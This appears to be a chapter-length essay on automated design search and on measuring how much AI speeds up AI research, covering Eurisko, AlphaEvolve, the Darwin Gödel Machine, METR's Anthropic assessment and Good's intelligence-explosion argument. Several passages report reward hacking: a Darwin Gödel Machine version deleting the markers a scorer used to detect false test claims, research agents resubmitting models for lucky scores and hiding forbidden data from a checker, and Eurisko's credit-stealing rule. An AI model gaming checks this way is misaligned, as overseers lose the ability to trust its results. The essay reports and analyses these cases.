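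Suppose an engineer has to place five components, A to E, in a row on a chip. Wires join C to A, A to E, E to B, and B to D, and the engineer wants as little wire as possible. The program starts with alphabetical order, swaps two components, measures the wire and keeps the new order only if the total is shorter. A lucky run might go like this:

| Change | New order | Lengths of the four wires | Total | Decision |
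| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D E | 2 + 4 + 3 + 2 | 11 | |
| Swap B and E | A E C D B | 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 | 7 | Keep |
| Swap A and D | D E C A B | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 | 10 | Discard |
| Swap E and C | A C E D B | 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 6 | Keep |
| Swap D and B | A C E B D | 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 5 | Keep |
| Swap A and C | C A E B D | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 4 | Keep |

Four wires can't have a total length below 4, so no order is better than the last one. Nothing in the program represents why that order is good. A person could have solved this problem by looking at it, since there are only 120 possible orders. But a thousand components can fill a thousand places in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, which is too many for anyone to look at.

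The example also shows two ways a search can go wrong. First, a program that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a layout that no single swap improves, even though a very different layout would be better. Simulated annealing, an old remedy, accepts some bad swaps early on and fewer later. Second, the score can leave out something that matters. If A and C both run hot, the winning layout may overheat, because the engineer asked only for short wires.

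### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the most famous early system of this kind. His first discovery program, AM (1976), explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. It started from simple concepts, altered their definitions and kept the resulting concepts that its rules rated as interesting.

AM worked partly because of the programming language it used, LISP. A short LISP program might treat two lists as equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. When AM deleted the condition about first items, the program treated any two lists of the same length as equal, which is close to the idea of a number. The same method would have found very little in a language where most small changes produce nonsense.

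AM eventually stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it apparently failed because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Rules that suit lists, for example, are of limited use for prime numbers. To address this, Lenat built Eurisko, which could alter its own heuristics as well as its designs. Lenat (1983) reported results in eight areas, including number theory, LISP programming, three-dimensional chip components and the design of naval fleets.

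The fleets were for *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game in which players spend a fixed budget on ships. Eurisko fought simulated battles and altered its fleets according to the results. It settled on many small, slow ships, whereas people tended to build fewer, larger ones. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules a week before the next one, and Eurisko won again, partly by destroying its own damaged ships. According to the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, the organisers then threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered a third time.

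The program's share in this is less clear. The journalist George Johnson wrote that Eurisko discovered its own principles of fleet design "with some help from its inventor". Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone.

One of Eurisko's heuristics soon reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat couldn't see why. It turned out that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

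Eurisko stalled because people had to enter many concepts and starting heuristics by hand for each new field. This led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts. L5 News' *Space and Advanced Technology* praised Eurisko's chip components as novel and attractive but called the program's ability to find new ways of representing knowledge "sharply limited". In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled the excitement over AM and observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

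Other researchers couldn't easily check Eurisko's results because Lenat kept the code to himself. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the programmer White_Flame reports finding it in public archives after a conversation in November 2023, about forty years after the tournaments. So Eurisko is decent evidence that a search can surprise experts in a game with exact rules, but weak evidence for anything broader.

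### Searching for better neural networks

In 2016 two Google researchers, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, applied automated design search to AI. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, one neural network generated descriptions of others, including how many layers each should have and how the layers should connect. The program built each network, trained it to recognise small photographs and tested it on photographs it had not seen. Its accuracy served as a reward, which made the first network more likely to generate similar descriptions.

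The search trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at a time. The best network, which no person had designed, got 3.65% of the test photographs wrong, compared with 3.74% for the best comparable human design. The gain was real but small for the money spent.

Later researchers tested whether the search methods worked better than random choice. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019) picked networks at random from the same kinds of options and did about as well as a leading search method on photographs, and better on a language task. Kaicheng Yu and colleagues (2020) found that several well-known methods were, on average, no better than random choice. This is probably because people had already done much of the design work by defining the options so well that most of the candidates were good.

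Turing discussed when random guessing makes sense, using the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Random guessing works well when there are many answers, but this problem has only one, 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing takes about 150 tries on average.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, deliberately made good candidates very rare. Each candidate was a small program with three parts, for setting things up, making predictions and learning from mistakes. All three parts began empty. The search added, removed and altered instructions, using basic mathematical operations and no ready-made pieces of a neural network. At each step it took a random sample from its population of programs, copied the best one with a change, and removed the oldest.

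The programs had to learn to distinguish two kinds of tiny photograph, a task so small that one processor core could test thousands of candidate programs a second. Random search did far worse than evolution because almost every random program is useless. Evolution first produced simple linear methods, then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the method developers use today. It also added some refinements that people had already invented. The best program scored about 84%, compared with 82% for a similar hand-designed network.

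This was the closest anyone had come to letting a computer invent machine learning from nothing, but the computer mostly reinvented textbook methods on toy problems. Scaling it up would be hard, because a test that takes a fraction of a millisecond for a toy program takes weeks for a large language model.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published a method in *Nature* for placing the large blocks of a chip, a larger version of the five-component example. A neural network places one block at a time and receives a score at the end, based on wire length, component density and wiring congestion. The team reported that in under six hours the method produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months. Google has since used the method, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its AI chips.

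Other chip designers disputed the comparison. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as best they could and published an assessment in 2023. They found that simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, and human experts both generally did better. Google's team replied that the group had not first trained the network on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* attached an editor's note to Google's paper during the dispute, then removed it in 2024 and let the paper stand with an addendum.

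Google's reply is serious, because practising on earlier chips is supposed to be the method's main advantage. But the practice chips are confidential, so outsiders can't run the full comparison. Google's use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts are good enough to manufacture, and a company would probably not keep using a method that made its chips worse. Its use doesn't show that the layouts are better than a well-tuned older search would have produced.

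One problem is that judging a layout properly takes slow commercial software, so the search relies on a quick approximate score. A layout that scores well can still perform poorly in the finished chip.

### Language models as the source of variation

The searches above mostly make changes blindly. A language model has been trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, and it can suggest changes that have some chance of working. This is roughly the second channel that Turing wanted, because much of the information the model uses doesn't have to come from the score.

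Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A person gives it a program to improve and an automatic way to score it. The system gives a language model some of the best programs so far and prompts it for changes, then runs and scores the results and stores the good ones. Its best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, needed 49.

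DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and a faster calculation that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These are Google's figures, but anyone can check the matrix method by multiplying it out. I count that method as a clear case of a computer finding a design that people had looked for and missed.

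The Darwin Gödel Machine, also built in 2025, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies such a search to the program that does the searching. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier proposal for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, grouped that proposal with methods that would consider every possible program up to some length, and judged this approach infeasible in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of requiring a proof.

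The system starts with a simple coding agent, which is a language model plus software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent proposes a change to its own software, and the new version attempts a set of programming problems. The system keeps an archive of versions that work, including mediocre ones, because a mediocre version sometimes has better descendants than the current best one. After 80 rounds, the score on one programming benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

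The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts before choosing one. The language model never changed, and neither did some parts of the search process. Zhang's team also asked for agents that stopped claiming to have run tests they hadn't run. One version cheated, getting a perfect score by removing the markers that the scorer used to detect false claims.

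### Automated researchers with a score

In the experiments so far, people posed one well-defined problem and the program worked on it. Research also involves reading, choosing an approach and judging whether it worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of this work AI systems could do on ten "alignment failures". These are ways a model behaves badly, such as flattering users, stating things it knows to be false or helping with a disguised harmful request.

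They gave each problem to five copies of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three authors work. The agents read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method lost if it clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

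Their score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If a model resists 60% of disguised harmful requests before training and 80% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve, which makes it harder to succeed by doing well on only one. When the researchers let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others.

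For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case when another AI system held long conversations with the models to provoke bad behaviour. But the failures were mitigated, not necessarily cured. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

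For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat theirs on all seven failures for which they offered ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had one attempt and no results to learn from, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. In a more interesting test, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups of runs did about equally well.

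The agents weren't especially original. On flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach. In a single trial run without the survey of earlier work, the result dropped from 29% to 21%. The agents were good at quickly finding which known idea worked and tuning it, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In a few, they tried to hide forbidden training data from the program that checked their code.

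A smaller experiment is closer to computers designing their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on the ten failures to 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and people chose the ten failures, so the result is weak evidence about alignment as a whole.

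### Automated researchers without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a different kind of task. The agents had to write papers on the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the original authors graded the agents' papers.

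The agents had six days, $3,000 for the language model, a separate budget for GPUs, and full use of a computer and the web. They did all the engineering, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but this did not happen.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The problems came later, when the agents tested good ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and moved on to less interesting ones. In the persona project, the agent had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other, the agent tried six approaches within fourteen hours, rejected them all,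 and then argued that no such detector could work, a conclusion one grader called "a huge leap".

Both agents finished with over half of their language-model budget unspent, even though their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, although it used more realistic data and spent all its money in just over two days.

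Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and most of the logs so others can check. I don't think bias explains the result, since both papers also broke the conference's page limit and the agents' own reviewers found many of the same faults. Newer models might well do better, and the team plans to test some.

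Other AI-written papers have passed review. A system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviewing is inconsistent, and Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated its review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes.

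### The score and the goal

The same model succeeded in Chen's study and failed in Kirgis's. The most important difference between the tasks is probably that Chen's agents could find out in half an hour whether an idea had worked. In AlphaEvolve and AutoML-Zero, a computer could also test each candidate quickly, and the test measured more or less what people wanted. Google's chip layouts are harder to judge because the quick score is only an approximation. Kirgis's agents had no score they could trust, so they had to decide for themselves when an idea had failed and what counted as a good answer, and they did this badly.

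A score that is easy to compute isn't enough if it is also easy to exploit. Eurisko's credit-stealing rule, the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers and the lucky resubmissions in Chen's study are all examples of this problem, and a more capable search program will be better at finding such exploits.

Much therefore depends on whether people can build reliable scores for open-ended research. The AI reviewers that the agents in Kirgis's study ran on their own drafts are a possible start. They never accepted either paper, while an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well as the agents' own. Such reviewers would have to be tested on a mixture of good and bad papers. If they proved reliable, developers could use their scores to train agents, and open-ended research would start to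 resemble the kind of research that succeeded, where reliable scores already exist.

People also chose the goal every time, whether it was short wires, fast multiplication or less flattery. This part of Lovelace's objection still holds, but it matters less than it may seem, because people could choose "a machine that thinks" as the goal. For thinking in the behavioural sense, they could score candidates with tests like those in the forecasters' definitions, though each test of a large model would be slow and expensive. Nobody has a test for thinking in the inner sense, so a search could produce a machine that thinks in this way only by accident, and nobody would know that it had.

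## How much does AI already speed up the building of AI?

Chen's agents found useful training methods for $4 an hour, and AlphaEvolve cut 1% off the training time of Google's Gemini models. So AI systems can do some AI research tasks. But a company that builds AI has thousands of such tasks, plus a lot of other work, and automating some of them may not get its next model finished much sooner.

Discussions of how much AI speeds up AI development often confuse three quantities. The first is the share of the work that AI does, such as the percentage of a company's code that it writes. The second is how much more an engineer or researcher gets done with AI than without it. The third is how much faster the company's models improve with AI's help. Forecasting when thinking machines will arrive requires the third, which is also the hardest to measure.

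### From a share of the code to the pace of progress

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. She starts using an AI system that writes 80% of her code. She still writes the remaining 20% herself, which takes 3.2 hours, and she needs perhaps 6.4 hours to explain what she wants and check the results. The other 24 hours of her week, which she spends in meetings, reading results and deciding what to try, stay the same. Her old week's work now takes 33.6 hours, so her own speed-up is 40/33.6, or about 1.2, far below the fivefold speed-up that the 80% figure might suggest.

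Now suppose the AI gets so good that she and her colleagues do their work twelve times as fast. Each improvement to their model used to take four weeks of people's work and six weeks of computers running experiments and training. The four weeks shrink to a third of a week, but the six don't change, so an improvement takes 6.3 weeks instead of ten, and progress is only 1.6 times as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster component helps a whole system:

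overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on the component that was sped up, and k is how many times faster that component became. With s = 0.4, even an infinite k makes the whole process only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times faster.

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing the same work. Researchers with time to spare can plan their experiments better and so learn more from the same six weeks of computing. They can also try ideas they would once have skipped.

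However, some progress comes from companies training models with more compute each year rather than from research. If half of a company's yearly gain comes from extra compute and half from better methods, and AI doubles the pace at which the methods improve, overall progress becomes 1.5 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2). To double overall progress while compute grows at its usual rate, the methods would have to improve three times as fast.

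### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Most of these self-reported figures measure shares of work or individual output.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its software in May 2026. It also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this second figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

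Kwa (2026) thinks the eightfold increase still implies a large gain in productivity. He works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most capable AI models. He argues that if a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be, every standard economic model he considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

A simple model shows where a number like that can come from. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to

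Cᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else she does, and a is the share of her time that goes on coding. If C rises eightfold and N stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8ᵃ. For someone who spends a third of her time coding, that is the cube root of 8, which is 2. But if AI writes such long-winded code that eight lines do the work of three old ones, the factor is the cube root of 3, or about 1.4. So a lot depends on the assumption about quality, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

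Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", though people still supervise this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends partly on how accurate those ratings are. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much Claude speeds up the work. If Claude leads the easiest quarter of the projects, the company might have finished them quickly anyway.

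OpenAI announced in September, in its post *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The largest estimate comes from polls on Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat program. Employees voted with emoji on how much faster AI made them, and in October the average answer for the company's best internal model was about 12 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and people can be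 12 times as fast at their own jobs while the company as a whole speeds up much less, as the ten-week example shows.

### Timing developers with and without AI

An experiment can measure how much AI speeds up a worker without relying on anyone's impression. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

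The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to be suspicious of the Slack polls.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned that they were unreliable. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

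The experiment stopped working because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part if they had to do half of their work without it, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably also put people off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One held back tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

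This kind of selection can hide a very large effect. Suppose AI makes a programmer ten times as fast on half of his tasks and no faster on the rest. If he submits only the rest, the experiment will show no speedup.

Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and that its own estimates are likely too low, though it can't say by how much. Among other changes, it is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and assigning each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

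### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even a perfect experiment on programmers wouldn't measure how fast a company's models improve. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find that out, and it published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on its training compute, the efficiency gains in its methods, and its spending on running AI agents. METR also saw surveys and staff numbers and held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor had access to the unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work,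 though AI companies give it free use of their models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

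METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It leaves out an important source of uncertainty, which is how difficulty is distributed across the questions. Suppose one model raises the best score on a test from 50% to 60%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. Which improvement was bigger depends on how hard the remaining questions are compared with the earlier ones, so anyone who builds an index has to make an assumption about this. When METR varied that assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. That range runs from an acceleration that would hardly matter to one that would matter a great deal, so the index is weak evidence for any particular number.

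It is better evidence that something changed. METR dated each model by the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it, which let it put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. Three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

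In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding the internal models makes that explanation much less plausible. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

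METR listed reasons why it might be too high or too low. The index is built from tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on the other things people do. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen further.

Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of the acceleration in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. For example, suppose Anthropic gained 10 points a year while its rivals gained 13, and Anthropic then sped up to 19. It would be improving at 1.9 times its own earlier rate, but only about 1.5 times its rivals' earlier rate.

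### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The acceleration is surprising, and METR had expected beforehand to find any marked acceleration surprising, because research tends to get harder as it goes on and progress depends so much on compute. If half of Anthropic's normal gain comes from growing compute, an overall pace 1.9 times the earlier one means its methods are improving 2.8 times as fast as before.

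METR's guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Taking the overall pace as double, 80% of the increase would be 0.8, so Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help. AI would then be multiplying its progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. (The comparison is with the AI that Anthropic was already using before October 2025. Compared with no AI at all, the multiple would be somewhat larger.)

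The 80% is a subjective estimate, and some of the evidence behind it is secret. One researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments were never run. With AI, the researcher said, the staff now test far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have proposed a more general version of the point about hiring. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't determine how much of it came from AI. This can be reconciled with METR's findings, because METR ruled out only one input, training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The money that Anthropic spends on running Claude as a research agent could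 also count as spending in one analysis and as a contribution from AI in another.

If the acceleration comes mostly from growing budgets, it will fade when budgets stop growing so fast. Better models could keep it going if it comes mostly from AI, but whether they would is a separate and harder question.

Epoch AI found another possible cause in public data. Compared with a single steady trend since 2023, AI progress has sped up on three of the four measures Epoch examined. This seems to be due to "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

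Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, around the middle of METR's baseline period. The baseline rate therefore partly reflects non-reasoning models, which improved more slowly. The switch to reasoning models could explain some of the acceleration even if AI did none of the research. It doesn't explain a further rise during 2026 as well, because all the leading models were already reasoning models by then.

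### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered but not what Anthropic had removed. It concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. Naam called it irresponsible for a company to withhold this evidence while claiming that AI will soon double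 its pace of progress.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for the details of training methods. It's weaker for results such as the total speed-up, because a competitor could learn little from them about how to achieve them. METR says the redactions also limited its ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Earlier disputes between METR and Anthropic show why outsiders might want to see the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small, asked questions that were too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed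 up research before it could do all of it.

By the next report, in August, that possibility was the main issue. In the public version, Anthropic claimed that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

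METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

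The estimates are so close to two that the wording of the threshold matters. If overall progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's progress could therefore have doubled without AI alone having doubled it. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy.

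### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Naam thinks much of this discussion relies too heavily on benchmarks, and he prefers data on what AI does inside the companies. OpenAI's September post included monthly success rates from January to July for tasks of different lengths. Google published a similar chart, for a single period, when it announced Gemini Argon. In November, OpenAI released a longer series with a revised method.

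From these charts, Naam calculated the longest task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the software tools that the AI uses.

Benchmarks suggest that AI can complete far longer tasks. People often estimate a new model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, from its score on a capabilities index. Naam finds that such estimates, roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, are 33 and 41 times the real figures. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in that exact area might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the estimates by ten would still leave them three or four times the real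 figures.

Much of the rest is probably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. A benchmark task has a clear goal, everything needed to reach it, and an automatic way of judging the result, while a request from a colleague may have none of these. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update of 20 November, that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

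An assistant that is reliable only on short tasks can still save a lot of time, so Naam's figures don't necessarily rule out a doubling of Anthropic's progress. Suppose a researcher has a 16-minute task, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and it takes her four minutes to explain the task and check the answer. If she does the task herself whenever the AI fails, she spends 4 + 0.2 × 16, or 7.2 minutes on average, which is less than half the time she would need without the AI. If explaining and checking took 14 minutes, the average would be 17.2 minutes, and she would be faster without the AI.

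So the effort of checking matters as much as the length of the task, and Naam's 80% figure doesn't include it. The figure also isn't direct evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

Naam also reports that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks had predicted. This is a more serious challenge because it concerns the rate of improvement. The slow growth may be due to researchers giving better models harder work. If they hand over only simple 15-minute tasks in June and fiddly ones in October, the success rate can stay flat while the model improves. The choice of tasks also affected METR's second experiment, which missed the tasks that programmers held back. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it affects the 80% figure.

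The short tasks do count against the idea that AI systems are already close to running long projects alone. Naam and METR mostly agree on this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and in McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This also fits the experience of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did all the engineering for two papers and then made poor decisions about what to investigate.

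METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. It found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

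## Would machines that design better machines keep accelerating?

AI may already have helped Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before. Better models could then help people build still better ones, and several of the shorter forecasts for AGI depend on this loop getting stronger. But the loop could also die away if each improvement leads to a smaller one, just as feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker fades when each trip round the circuit makes the sound quieter.

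### Good's argument

I. J. Good gave the best-known argument that machines designing better machines would keep accelerating. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), I. J. Good described how machines might come to design better machines. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for slightly more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He called the resulting progress "explosive", meaning far faster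 than any science had ever developed. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but he bet against it.

The full argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
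4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument starts from a machine that already beats everyone at design, so we can learn very little from it about how or when people would build that machine. Good wanted a better understanding of the brain for that step, though in 1959 he had allowed that people might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. Until that machine exists, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together, which describes AI-assisted research fairly well.

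The third step is stronger than it looks. If people build the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself, because worse designers designed it. But the definition compares the machine with any one person, while thousands of people would have worked on it over decades. A single copy might achieve less than the whole profession, though that matters less if its owners can run thousands of copies.

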